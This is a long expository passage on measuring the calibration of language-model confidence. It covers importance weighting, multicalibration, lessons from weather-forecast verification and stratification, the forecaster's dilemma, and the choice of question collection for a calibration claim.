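The method needs accurate probabilities, so the program that estimates them must be well calibrated. Small errors matter most where *g* is low. Estimating 49% instead of 50% changes the weight only from 1 to 1.04, while estimating 1% instead of 2% changes it from 49 to 99. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) prove that if no weight exceeds *U*, the mean squared error of the weights is at most (1 + *U*)⁴ times that of the probabilities. For *U* = 10, that factor is 14,641.

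Bad weights don't always produce a bad estimate. If *ŵ* is the estimated weight, the error in the overconfidence gap is

$$\hat G_T-G_T=\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat w-w)(c-y)\big].$$

Errors in the weights cancel out if they average zero and are unrelated to the model's overconfidence. They distort the calibration estimate when, for example, the program underestimates how typical the hard questions are.

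The program may also pick up differences that have nothing to do with correctness. Benchmark questions are usually tidy, while users leave out capital letters and make typing mistakes. The program can use these differences to identify nearly every benchmark question, so it gives most of them weights near zero, and the estimate depends on a handful of untidy ones. The developer could clean up the text first, but if typing mistakes make the model answer worse, the estimate would be too optimistic.

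### How well weighting has worked

Park and colleagues tested weighting on image classifiers. They had labeled images from one set and unlabeled images from another, and used the weights to fit the temperature in temperature scaling. For a classifier trained on USPS handwritten digits and applied to MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, the ECE was 0.369 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.077 with the weighted version. But for a classifier trained on MNIST and applied to photographs of house numbers, weighting raised the ECE from 0.103 to 0.255.

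Park and colleagues tried weighting on seven changes of dataset. It lowered the error in five, though by less than half a point in two of those. The weights varied greatly when they repeated the procedure on the same data. On the house numbers, most of the labeled digits had weights near zero, so the result depended on a few images whose weights were unreliable. Adding a step that makes the two sets of images harder to tell apart lowered the average error on the house numbers to 0.086, but the error still varied a lot between runs.

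*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) mainly addresses the problem of very large weights. The method raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which it chooses automatically. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, a power of one half reduces a weight of 49 to 7, and a power of 0 makes all the weights equal. The method also uses quantities whose averages are known, such as the weights themselves, to cancel some of the random error.

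| Mean ECE on the target | No correction | Ordinary temperature | Park and colleagues' method | Wang and colleagues' method | Temperature fitted with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of objects, MDD classifier | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| Pictures of objects, MCD classifier | 0.284 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Product reviews | 0.167 | 0.092 | not reported | 0.059 | 0.022 |

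The review experiment is the closest to language models. A program learned to judge whether reviews of one kind of product, such as books, were positive, and then judged reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. Wang and colleagues' method removed about three quarters as much error as using labels from the new product would have, and ordinary temperature scaling removed about half as much.

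With exact weights, reweighting gives an unbiased estimate of a plain average such as the Brier score. The weighted ECE has also been described as unbiased in this case, but chance still inflates it, and the inflation is worse when the effective sample is smaller.

Tibshirani and colleagues' main result is a way to use weights to get reliable ranges instead of confidence values. Ordinary *conformal prediction* measures how far off a program's predictions were on cases with known outcomes. If 90% of the errors were smaller than 3 units, it reports each new prediction as plus or minus about 3 units. When the mix of new cases differs from the mix of old ones, the weighted version counts each past error according to the weight of its case.

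Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, and resampled the test cases to create a known shift. Ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 82.2% of the time without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The results varied more from trial to trial with weights. When they ran the unweighted method without a shift, using only as many cases as the effective sample size, the variation was almost the same as with weights, which is good evidence for the formula for effective sample size.

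This test was easier than the problem a language model developer faces. The data had only five variables, and the researchers created the shift by resampling, so covariate shift held exactly. Even so, one of their two classifiers sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of coming from the target. That would have made the case's weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probability at 99%. The guarantee also requires the graded data to cover every kind of case in the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition in its version of the theorem, and a more recent method, *KMM-CP* (2026), makes the same assumption.

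### One correction for many targets

Weighting requires a new set of weights for each target. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) show in *Universal adaptability* that a developer can instead correct the predictions once, using only the original data, and get accurate averages on many targets that nobody has specified yet.

The connection is with multicalibration, which corrects confidence on many overlapping groups at once. A group is a weight function that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, so the same idea extends to a family of weight functions with other values. Suppose that for every *v* in the family, the weighted gap on the benchmark, 𝔼<sub>*D*</sub>[*v*(*c* − *y*)], is at most *α* in size. For a target with weight function *w*, the overconfidence gap then satisfies

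$$|G_T|=\big|\mathbb{E}_D[w(c-y)]\big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\big|\mathbb{E}_D[v(c-y)]\big|}_{\le\,\alpha}+\;\mathbb{E}_D|w-v| .$$

If *w* is in the family, the last term is zero and the gap is at most *α*. Otherwise the bound grows with the distance from *w* to the nearest member. With history and mathematics, matching mean confidence to accuracy in each subject is enough, and the developer doesn't have to compute any weights.

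Kim and colleagues tested this on two American health surveys. They trained a program on one survey to predict whether people would die within 15 years, then used its average prediction to estimate the death rate in the other. The death rate was higher in the first survey (27.7%) than in the second (17.6%), partly because the first had twice the share of people over 75.

| Method | Error in the estimated death rate, in points |
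|---|---|
| Use the first survey's rate | 10.10 |
| Weight the first survey toward the second | 2.37 |
| Predictions without multicalibration | 1.11 |
| Predictions with multicalibration | 0.52 |
| Predictions trained on weighted data | 0.35 |

The multicalibrated program did well without any information about the second survey during training, but it wasn't the best for every group. Among people aged 18 to 24, its error was 1.76 points, compared with 6.03 for the uncorrected program and almost none for weighting.

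The family also has to match the shift. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues created increasingly extreme shifts of several kinds. Corrections based on decision trees worked when the shift also followed a decision tree, but failed by a wide margin when it followed a smooth curve.

This result guarantees only accurate averages. Suppose a model gives half of its mathematics answers with 90% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and is right on 60%. Its gap on mathematics is zero, but its ECE is 0.10, and it would be overconfident for users whose questions mostly draw 90% answers. *HappyMap* (2023) also points out that a condition weaker than multicalibration is enough for accurate averages. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration carries over to a new target. All these results assume that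 success rates stay the same and that someone chose the family well. Neither assumption is safe for language models, since corrections by topic often made confidence worse on other benchmarks.

### Filters on errors, and a fresh sample

Weighting by topic can't correct for a filter that kept questions because a model got them wrong. Suppose a benchmark builder starts with 1,000 history questions and 1,000 mathematics questions. The filter keeps every question our model gets wrong and a quarter of those it gets right.

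| Topic | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy after filtering | Accuracy before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 225 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 69% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 175 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 37% | 70% |
| Both | 400 of 1,600 | 400 of 400 | 50% | 80% |

Filtering also changed the mix of topics, leaving more mathematics questions than history questions. Weighting the topics equally raises the estimated accuracy from 50% to 53%. The estimate is still far below 80% because the filter lowered accuracy within each topic.

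An evaluator who knew that the filter was four times as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one could reverse the selection formula, giving each right answer a weight of 4 to recover the 80%. But this ratio depends on the model being tested and can vary by topic and confidence level, and benchmark builders rarely publish enough information to calculate it.

A classifier that reads the questions doesn't solve this either, because the filter removes every question that the filtering models always answer correctly. Those questions are missing from the benchmark, just as law was, so reweighting can't account for them. This is true even if we view the filtering as a kind of covariate shift, since it only changes which questions appear.

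Grading a random sample of the target questions avoids all these problems. The sample includes law questions if users ask them, reflects the difficulty of users' mathematics questions, and is unfiltered. It can also be small. When users' mathematics questions were harder than the benchmark's, the estimate from 1,000 reweighted answers was 74%, while the true figure was 62%. A random sample of 16 graded answers would typically be off by about the same 12 points. With 100 answers, the typical error would be about 5 points, which is small enough to show that something is wrong with the 74% estimate. If the weights were nearly right, though, a random sample would need about 700 graded answers to match the precision of the reweighted benchmark.

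The reweighted benchmark and a small graded sample of user questions work well together. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small labeled sample to correct a program's predictions on a large unlabeled one. The prediction could be a language model's confidence, perhaps after a correction fitted to the reweighted benchmark. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 74% over 10,000 user questions, and 100 of them are chosen at random and graded. On those 100, mean confidence is 76% and accuracy is 64%, a gap of 12 points. The estimated accuracy for all 10,000 is 74% − 12% = 62%. The sample's accuracy of 64% was slightly too high because the model happened to be more confident on the sampled questions than on the full set.

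How much this improves on the graded sample alone depends on discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model gives every answer the same confidence, the correction has no effect and the estimate is the sample's accuracy. The method also requires that whether an answer is graded not depend on the answer or the question. Answers graded because users complained about them don't meet this requirement, and neither does a random sample if the graders skip questions that only a lawyer could judge.

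## How weather forecasters verify forecasts by category

Meteorologists ran into the same difficulty when grading probability forecasts, long before language models existed. Rain forecasts may be calibrated over a whole country and year, yet be too high every winter. Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with actual weather *verification*. In *stratification*, they split the forecasts into groups, called *strata*, and verify each group separately.

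### One table, read by rows or by columns

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) treats verification as the study of a joint distribution, meaning how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome. Glahn (2004) considers it perhaps the most important paper Allan Murphy co-wrote.

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of a storm on each of 600 days, and only ever says 2% or 40%.

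| Forecast | Storm | No storm | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 550 | 600 |

If *f* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, we can factor the joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(f,y)=P(f)\,P(y\mid f)=P(y)\,P(f\mid y).$$

The first factorization corresponds to reading the table by rows. Storms came on 40 of the 100 days with a 40% forecast and on 10 of the 500 days with a 2% forecast, so the forecaster is calibrated. The second factorization corresponds to reading the table by columns, which measures discrimination. The forecaster gave the higher probability on 80% of the storm days and only 11% of the quiet days.

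The columns do not show whether the forecaster is calibrated. If the forecaster had said 50% instead of 2% and 95% instead of 40%, storm days and quiet days would be just as well separated, but both probabilities would be far too high.

### Two islands with random weather

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. Daily temperatures on each island follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The mean is *α* degrees above zero on the warm island and *α* degrees below zero on the cold one. The best a forecaster can do each day is state the island's long-run chance of a temperature above zero.

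Meteorologists measure *skill* against a reference forecast, usually the long-run frequency of the event. The *Brier skill score* is

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score of the forecasts}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}},$$

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. On either island alone, the forecast is the reference, and its skill is zero.

Suppose an evaluator pools the two islands. The temperature is above zero half the time across both, so the reference becomes a constant 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. If *α* is 1, the forecasts are 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and their Brier score is 0.1335. Their skill appears to be 1 − 0.1335/0.25 = 0.47.

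| *α* | Forecast, warm island | Forecast, cold island | Brier skill, pooled | AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

(These figures use exact probabilities. Hamill and Juras simulated the forecasts with 100 random draws a day.)

Within each island, the skill stays at 0 and the AUROC at 0.5 in every row. The pooled scores rise only because the islands' climates become more different. When the climates differ greatly, even a mediocre forecast gets a nearly perfect pooled score, which makes it hard to tell which of two forecasting methods is better.

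The forecasts are calibrated on each island and on both together, so pooling has inflated their skill and discrimination but not their calibration. The pooled scores still have meaning, because a traveler who doesn't know which island they will land on would learn a lot from hearing 84% or 16%, while islanders learn nothing because they already know where they live.

The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to every history answer and 70% to every mathematics answer, and is calibrated on both subjects. On a test with equal numbers of each, its AUROC would be 0.66, but on either subject alone it would be 0.5. The model's confidence would not help a mathematician decide which answers to check.

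Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts too. They scored 25 winters of American forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, using the equitable threat score, which counts correct "yes" forecasts after allowing for lucky hits and penalizes misses and false alarms. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted places into six classes by how often it rained that much, scored each class, and averaged the results weighted by class size.

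Part of the difference arises because pooling gives more weight to places where the event is common. In another simulation, Hamill and Juras combined an island where the forecasts were useless (a score of about 0) with one where they were good (0.53). The event was 11 times as common on the second island, which supplied over 98% of the correct "yes" forecasts. The pooled score was 0.50, while the average of the two islands' scores was 0.27.

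They recommend scoring each climate separately, or choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as the temperature exceeding the island's own median. They also suggest checking, before scoring any real forecasts, that a forecast of the local long-run frequency gets a score of zero. Scoring each climate separately is less reliable with small samples. If an evaluator estimates the local frequency from the same few cases used for scoring, the estimate fits those cases too well, and the forecasts look less skillful than they are.

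### What stratification reveals

Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, found that American rain probabilities were relatively well calibrated overall but differed by season, type of forecast and how far ahead the forecast was made. In the seasonal forecasts that Barnston et al. (2010) studied, skill generally varied more by season and region for rainfall than for temperature.

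Forecasters often predict a quantity such as temperature with an *ensemble*, a set of possible values from repeated runs of a weather model. To check an ensemble of nine values, a meteorologist sorts them and notes where the observed temperature falls. It may be below all nine, between any two neighbors, or above all nine, which makes ten positions. If the observation behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, each position should come up equally often over many forecasts, and a chart of the counts, called a *rank histogram*, should be roughly flat.

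Bröcker (2008) points out in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* that a flat histogram isn't enough to show that forecasts are reliable. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Each day, a forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to shift a copy of the correct distribution up or down by 1 degree, then forecasts an equal blend of the original and the shifted copy. The temperature falls below the forecast median on 69% of the days with an upward shift and 31% of the days with a downward shift. These errors cancel over all days, so the overall histogram is flat, but splitting the days by the coin toss reveals them.

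Each stratum contains fewer cases than the full dataset, so chance affects its results more. Weather also persists from one day to the next, so a hundred consecutive days provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, developed a test that accounts for this persistence. With 50 ensemble members and three strata, testing the full histograms would require estimating more than 11,000 covariances, so they summarize each histogram by a few features of its shape.

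### How stratification misleads

*Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables* (Bellier, Zin and Bontron, 2017) distinguishes three ways to split the cases: by the forecast, by the observation, or by something external to both. It shows that splitting by the observation makes the histograms of calibrated forecasts clearly uneven. On the hottest days of the year, for example, the observed temperature tends to lie near the top of even a calibrated ensemble.

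They recommend splitting by the forecast when using rank histograms, but warn that this can also create false errors. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank Histograms of Stratified Monte Carlo Ensembles*, had shown that stratification alone can make an ensemble appear inconsistent with the weather. The extreme case is an ensemble with one member. Suppose the member and the observed temperature are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is higher half the time. On days when the member is in the top tenth of its distribution, the observation is lower 95% of the time. The ensemble looks much too warm on those days, even though it was drawn from the right distribution.

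The member was high by chance, and that chance didn't affect the observation. If the forecaster had stated the whole distribution instead of one draw from it, splitting the days this way would have done no harm. Bröcker and Bouallègue avoid the problem by sorting the days by the average of all the members and the observation. This treats the observation exactly like another member, so the observation is still equally likely to take any position.

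### The forecaster's dilemma

If the public judges forecasters only when an extreme event has happened, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court later sentenced six scientists to prison in a trial over the failure to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

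We can see this by comparing the calibrated storm forecaster from the first table with two others over the same 600 days. One always gives the overall frequency, 8.3%, and the other always says 90%.

| Forecaster | Mean probability on storm days | Brier score, storm days only | Brier score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 2% or 40% | 32% | 0.480 | 0.056 |
| Always 8.3% | 8% | 0.840 | 0.076 |
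| Always 90% | 90% | 0.010 | 0.743 |

Lower scores are better, so the alarmist does much better than the calibrated forecaster on storm days but much worse over all days. On storm days alone, the calibrated forecaster also seems to have underestimated the danger by 68 points. Judging forecasters only on storm days is the same mistake as judging a language model only on the answers it got wrong.

Counting extreme cases more heavily, without dropping the others, also rewards exaggeration. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier penalty on storm days by *w*. A forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of

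$$w\,p\,(1-q)^2+(1-p)\,q^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A forecaster does best by multiplying the honest odds by *w*, just as the selection formula multiplies odds by the ratio of the chances of being kept. If storm days count nine times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 10% does best by reporting 50%. Lerch and colleagues generalize this to forecasts of a quantity, where the forecaster does best by multiplying the honest probability density by the weights and rescaling the result.

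They also simulated two forecasters. The first knew as much as anyone could about each case, and the second added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second had 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the second forecaster looked better. This reversal disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because a good forecaster then also predicts the extremes.

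Real economic forecasts show the same problem. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters looked worse than the simplest one on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

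*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting people to ask whether the demand forecast was any good. If they ask only on days when the shop runs out, even calibrated forecasts will seem too low. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now teaches this problem in its training slides, *Ensemble Verification II*.

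An evaluator who cares about extremes can ask about them every day, for example by scoring the stated probability of more than 50 mm of rain on wet and dry days alike. A *threshold-weighted score* does this for many thresholds and gives more weight to the high ones. In the simulation, one such score was 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster and 0.575 for the exaggerator, where lower is better. But these scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts. If no case in the sample reaches the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave extremes the lowest probability.

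### The rule for choosing strata

Verification categories should depend only on what the forecaster could have known when making the forecast. They can use the season, the station, the previous day's pressure or the stated probability, but not the day's actual rainfall, whether the forecast turned out wrong, or whether a newspaper wrote about the storm.

To see why the rule works, let *I* be everything the forecaster knew and *p* the chance of a storm given *I*. Let *S* be any stratum defined from *I*, and let *y* be 1 if a storm came and 0 if not. Then

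$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid p,S]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid I]\;\big|\;p,S\,\big]=p.$$

A forecaster who makes full use of the available information is therefore calibrated in every stratum that the rule allows. The first step fails if *S* depends on *y*, because knowing that a day is in the stratum then gives information the forecaster didn't have.

If forecasts are miscalibrated in an allowed stratum, they left out something relevant. That may not be the forecaster's fault. For example, a forecaster in one city may not have had a coastal station's readings that morning, though the service could arrange to send them in future.

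### Calibration for extremes

Good calibration over all days can hide errors about rare events, because these events contribute few cases to any average. Allen and colleagues point out that no proper scoring rule (a score that rewards honest forecasts) can reliably distinguish the correct distribution from one with the wrong extremes. They instead propose two checks based on a high threshold *t*.

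The first check compares how often extremes occur with their forecast frequency. Suppose a forecaster's daily probabilities of more than 50 mm of rain add up to 40 over 10,000 days, but more than 50 mm falls on 60 days. The ratio of observed to expected days is 1.5. It should be close to 1, so the forecasts underestimate the frequency of heavy rain.

The second check concerns how severe the extremes are. If *F(y)* is the forecast probability that rainfall will be at most *y*, and *Y* is the actual rainfall on a day that exceeds the threshold, the evaluator calculates

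$$Z=\frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

*Z* is the position of the actual amount within the part of the forecast above *t*. Across the 60 days, *Z* should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most values are close to 1, the forecasts underestimated the heaviest rain.

This second check is sound even though it selects days by their outcome, because it restricts the forecast in the same way. It compares the rainfall on days above 50 mm with what the forecast implied for those days if rainfall exceeded 50 mm. In the storm table, however, the evaluator compared storm days with probabilities meant for all days.

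Forecasts need to pass the checks on both frequency and severity. A forecaster who halves the probability of every amount above 50 mm underestimates how often those amounts occur, but passes the check on severity because their relative chances stay the same. A forecaster whose forecasts have the right average frequency of heavy rain but are unrelated to the day's conditions can pass the check on frequency and fail the one on severity.

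Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold rises toward the highest possible value. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) applies the idea to training forecast models and notes that any practical test must use a finite threshold. A higher threshold is closer to the extremes of interest but leaves fewer events to count.

### A fixed schedule of forecasts

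A weather service typically issues a forecast for each of its stations every day, so the set of forecasts to verify is settled before anyone knows the outcomes. The service still chooses where to put its stations and how to weight them, but an evaluator who left out the difficult days would leave visible gaps in the record.

Even a complete record helps predict future performance only if conditions stay similar. Bröcker and Bouallègue stress that all statistical verification depends on this. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found that American long-range forecasts were strongly biased toward cool and dry conditions, probably because 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline.

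Weather forecasters issue forecasts on a schedule, but a question-answering model receives a question only when someone decides to ask it. People may stop asking about subjects on which the model has misled them, whereas the quality of today's forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's weather. An evaluator can apply the rule for choosing strata to any collection of questions, but the rule doesn't determine which questions belong in the collection or how often each should count.

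## Which questions a calibration claim should name

The mathematics of calibration works for any collection of questions, so it doesn't determine which collection a developer should use. Most developers of language models currently avoid the choice by publishing no calibration figure.

### What developers and evaluators report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The documents for all nine models gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review is only an illustration, and the paper says it may have missed isolated cases.

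OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU and found that training on human feedback had made calibration worse. The plot covered only multiple-choice exam questions and used token probabilities, which people who chat with a model never see.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. This would usually take little extra work, because the calculation requires only a confidence and a grade for each answer. But they call calibration "a basic property of every model", and a leaderboard column of calibration errors would encourage readers to treat it as one. The hard-easy effect alone would make such a column misleading across benchmarks of different difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to say which kind of confidence they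 measured, but not how they chose the questions.

Independent evaluators tend to describe their questions better. For example, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose ranking of fifteen models appeared earlier, explain in *Confidence Bench* that one of them wrote all 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories, without help from a language model. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. They publish the prompt they use to ask models for their confidence, and they count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

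Under that rule, each refusal counts as a perfectly calibrated answer, because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. A model could therefore lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by refusing questions on which it is miscalibrated. This matters for a model like GPT-5 Nano, which gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. The Brier score, the benchmark's main measure, is harder to exploit because each refusal receives an average penalty of 0.1875.

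The margins of error in ffrench-Constant et al. measure only how much a model's results varied when it answered the same 200 questions three times. Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5% right every time, so its margin is zero. On 200 new questions of the same kind, its accuracy could easily differ by 3 points or more.

*Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line tasks, resamples the tasks 1,000 times so that its margins of error reflect the chance involved in which tasks were included. It defines confidence as the average of five estimates made before the model attempts the task, and it counts a run that ends in an error as a failure. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, excludes answers without a numerical confidence and lists them. Its models routinely gave 90–100% confidence and were right far less often. The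 two papers' figures aren't comparable because they treat unusable responses differently, but readers can see this because both papers state their rules.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, show how much a careful description of the question set can add to a calibration claim. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability and then worked on all of them for about three weeks. Eight turned out to have been settled before the model gave its probabilities, and five were badly stated. In two of those five, the model exploited a missing condition, so its answers were correct for the conjectures as written but not as intended. The paper reports the results under four definitions of the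 question set.

| Question set | Problems | Solved | Mean confidence | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 100 | 13 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| Still open when the model gave its confidence | 92 | 11 | 61.5% | 12.0% | 0.495 | 0.660 |
| The same, with the two loophole answers counted as failures | 92 | 9 | 61.5% | 9.8% | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| The same, without the five badly stated problems | 87 | 9 | 61.7% | 10.3% | 0.513 | 0.714 |

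Under every definition, the model was overconfident by about 50 points. Keeping only problems above 50% confidence can't explain this, because a calibrated model stays calibrated when problems are selected by its confidence. But the study therefore provides no evidence about problems the model considered unlikely to be solved. Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for the success rate in the last row. That interval is probably too narrow, since one method solved three of the nine problems and another solved two.

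### Six collections a claim could name

A developer who decides to publish a calibration claim could base it on any of these collections.

| Questions | Who could use the claim | What it takes to check | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark | Researchers comparing models | Little, because an answer key exists | Train on the questions, or publish only the benchmark where confidence happens to match accuracy |
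| The deployment distribution | The company, its insurer, a regulator | Access to users' messages, and people to grade a random sample | Pick a favorable month, or make the model decline awkward questions |
| Each of several named groups | Anyone who can tell which group a question belongs to | About 250 graded answers per confidence bin in each group | Define the groups after seeing the results |
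| One user's questions | That user | Months of graded answers from one person | Give every answer the user's average accuracy as its confidence |
| The worst group in a family | A buyer who doesn't yet know which groups will matter | Graded answers from every group, with an allowance for chance | Leave the weak groups out of the family |
| The questions a decision depends on | Whoever makes the decision | Graded answers on one side of a cutoff | Give almost no answers a confidence above the cutoff |

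The trick in the one-user row also works for most of the other rows, because a system can report each group's average accuracy as its confidence. Any of these claims should therefore include a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, which would reveal the trick.

Outsiders can repeat a benchmark test, but they usually can't check a claim about users' questions, because only the company has the messages. The company could let an outside auditor draw the sample. The company also has to decide whether to sample messages or users. Drawing messages at random mostly measures calibration for the heaviest users, while drawing users at random and taking one message from each counts every user equally.

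A claim about a model's worst-calibrated group is demanding, but chance makes that group's calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and an evaluator grades 100 answers in each of 50 groups. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so the model would typically seem overconfident by about 9 points in the group with the lowest score. The evaluator should grade new answers from that group before publishing a figure for it.

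A pharmacy that uses a model to answer questions about drug interactions is an example of the last row. Having a pharmacist check an answer costs $5, and acting on a wrong one costs $50 on average. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, so the pharmacy accepts answers the model gives with more than 90% confidence and checks the rest.

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE | Cost of the miscalibration |
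|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 40% | 0.09 | $0 |
| 95% | 100 | 75% | 0.02 | $750 |

The calibration error at 50% costs the pharmacy nothing, because it would check those answers anyway. At 95%, the pharmacy accepts 100 answers without checking them, and the 25 wrong ones cost it $1,250. Checking all 100 would have cost $500. A developer who fixed only the calibration error at 50% would cut the ECE from 0.11 to 0.02 without saving the pharmacy any money. The pharmacy should ask how often answers above 90% confidence are right, and what share of all answers they make up. If 95% of those answers were right, grading a random sample of about 180 would usually be enough to show that their accuracy was above 90%.

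A developer of a general-purpose product doesn't know its customers' cutoffs, so the best default is to test a random sample of users' questions and report separate results for a few groups chosen in advance. Users can then see how well calibrated the model is on questions that people like them ask, and the separate results reveal errors that can cancel out in an overall figure. A benchmark figure is still useful for comparing models, as long as the developer doesn't present it as a measure of calibration on users' questions.

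### Three views of the reference class problem

Three philosophical papers suggest how far statistics could take over this choice.

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't settle the probability of a single case, but argue that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. If two predictors seem equally good but differ by more than 10 points on at least 10% of cases, those cases can be split into two groups according to which predictor gives the higher probability. At least one group contains 5% or more of all cases, and the predictors' averages in that group are more than 10 points apart, so at least one average must be more than 5 points from the observed frequency. As in multicalibration, shifting that predictor's probabilities in the group toward the observed frequency lowers its Brier score, so repeating this step must end with two predictors that nearly agree on nearly all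 cases.

We can try this on the 1,000 answers from the multicalibration example. One predictor gives each answer the model's accuracy on its subject, which is 76% for medicine and 81% for everything else. The other gives each answer the model's accuracy in its language, which is 60% for Portuguese and 85% for English. They differ by more than 10 points only on the 200 Portuguese answers, where the first predictor averages 80% and the second 60%. The model's accuracy on those answers is 60%, so we lower the first predictor's values for them by 20 points. The two predictors are now within 10 points of each other on every answer. On the 40 medical questions in Portuguese they give 56% and 60%, but the model gets only 40% of those right.

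Agreement between predictors therefore doesn't make them right about a small group, and Roth and Tolbert don't claim that it does. They estimate that making two fairly accurate predictors agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases would take about 34,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. A hospital that already records its patients' outcomes could collect that many more easily than a company that has to pay people to grade answers. The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution, so it can settle a dispute between two predictors on users' questions, but not one about whether to test them on users' questions or on trivia.

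Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes the common explanation that a risk score calibrated within groups "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8, meaning 80%, to people of two races, two ages and two sexes. It is calibrated within each race and each age, but not within each sex. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 corresponds to 80% among white people, 80% among 20-year-olds, 67.5% among women, and 70% among people who share all three traits. Calibration by race doesn't determine which figure to use for her.

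Hu adds that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we can define the group of people it gets wrong. That part of the argument is weaker, since nobody could identify this group in advance. But Emily's case doesn't depend on such a group, because her race, age and sex are known, and multicalibration on all three would give her 70%. Hu replies that adding groups may improve predictions without showing that we have found the right group for each person, and further facts about Emily could change the figure again.

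A language model's overall calibration figure applies to a particular answer only if the reader knows nothing else about the question that affects how likely the answer is to be correct. A reader who knows that the question is about tax law, and that the model does badly on tax law, shouldn't rely on the overall figure.
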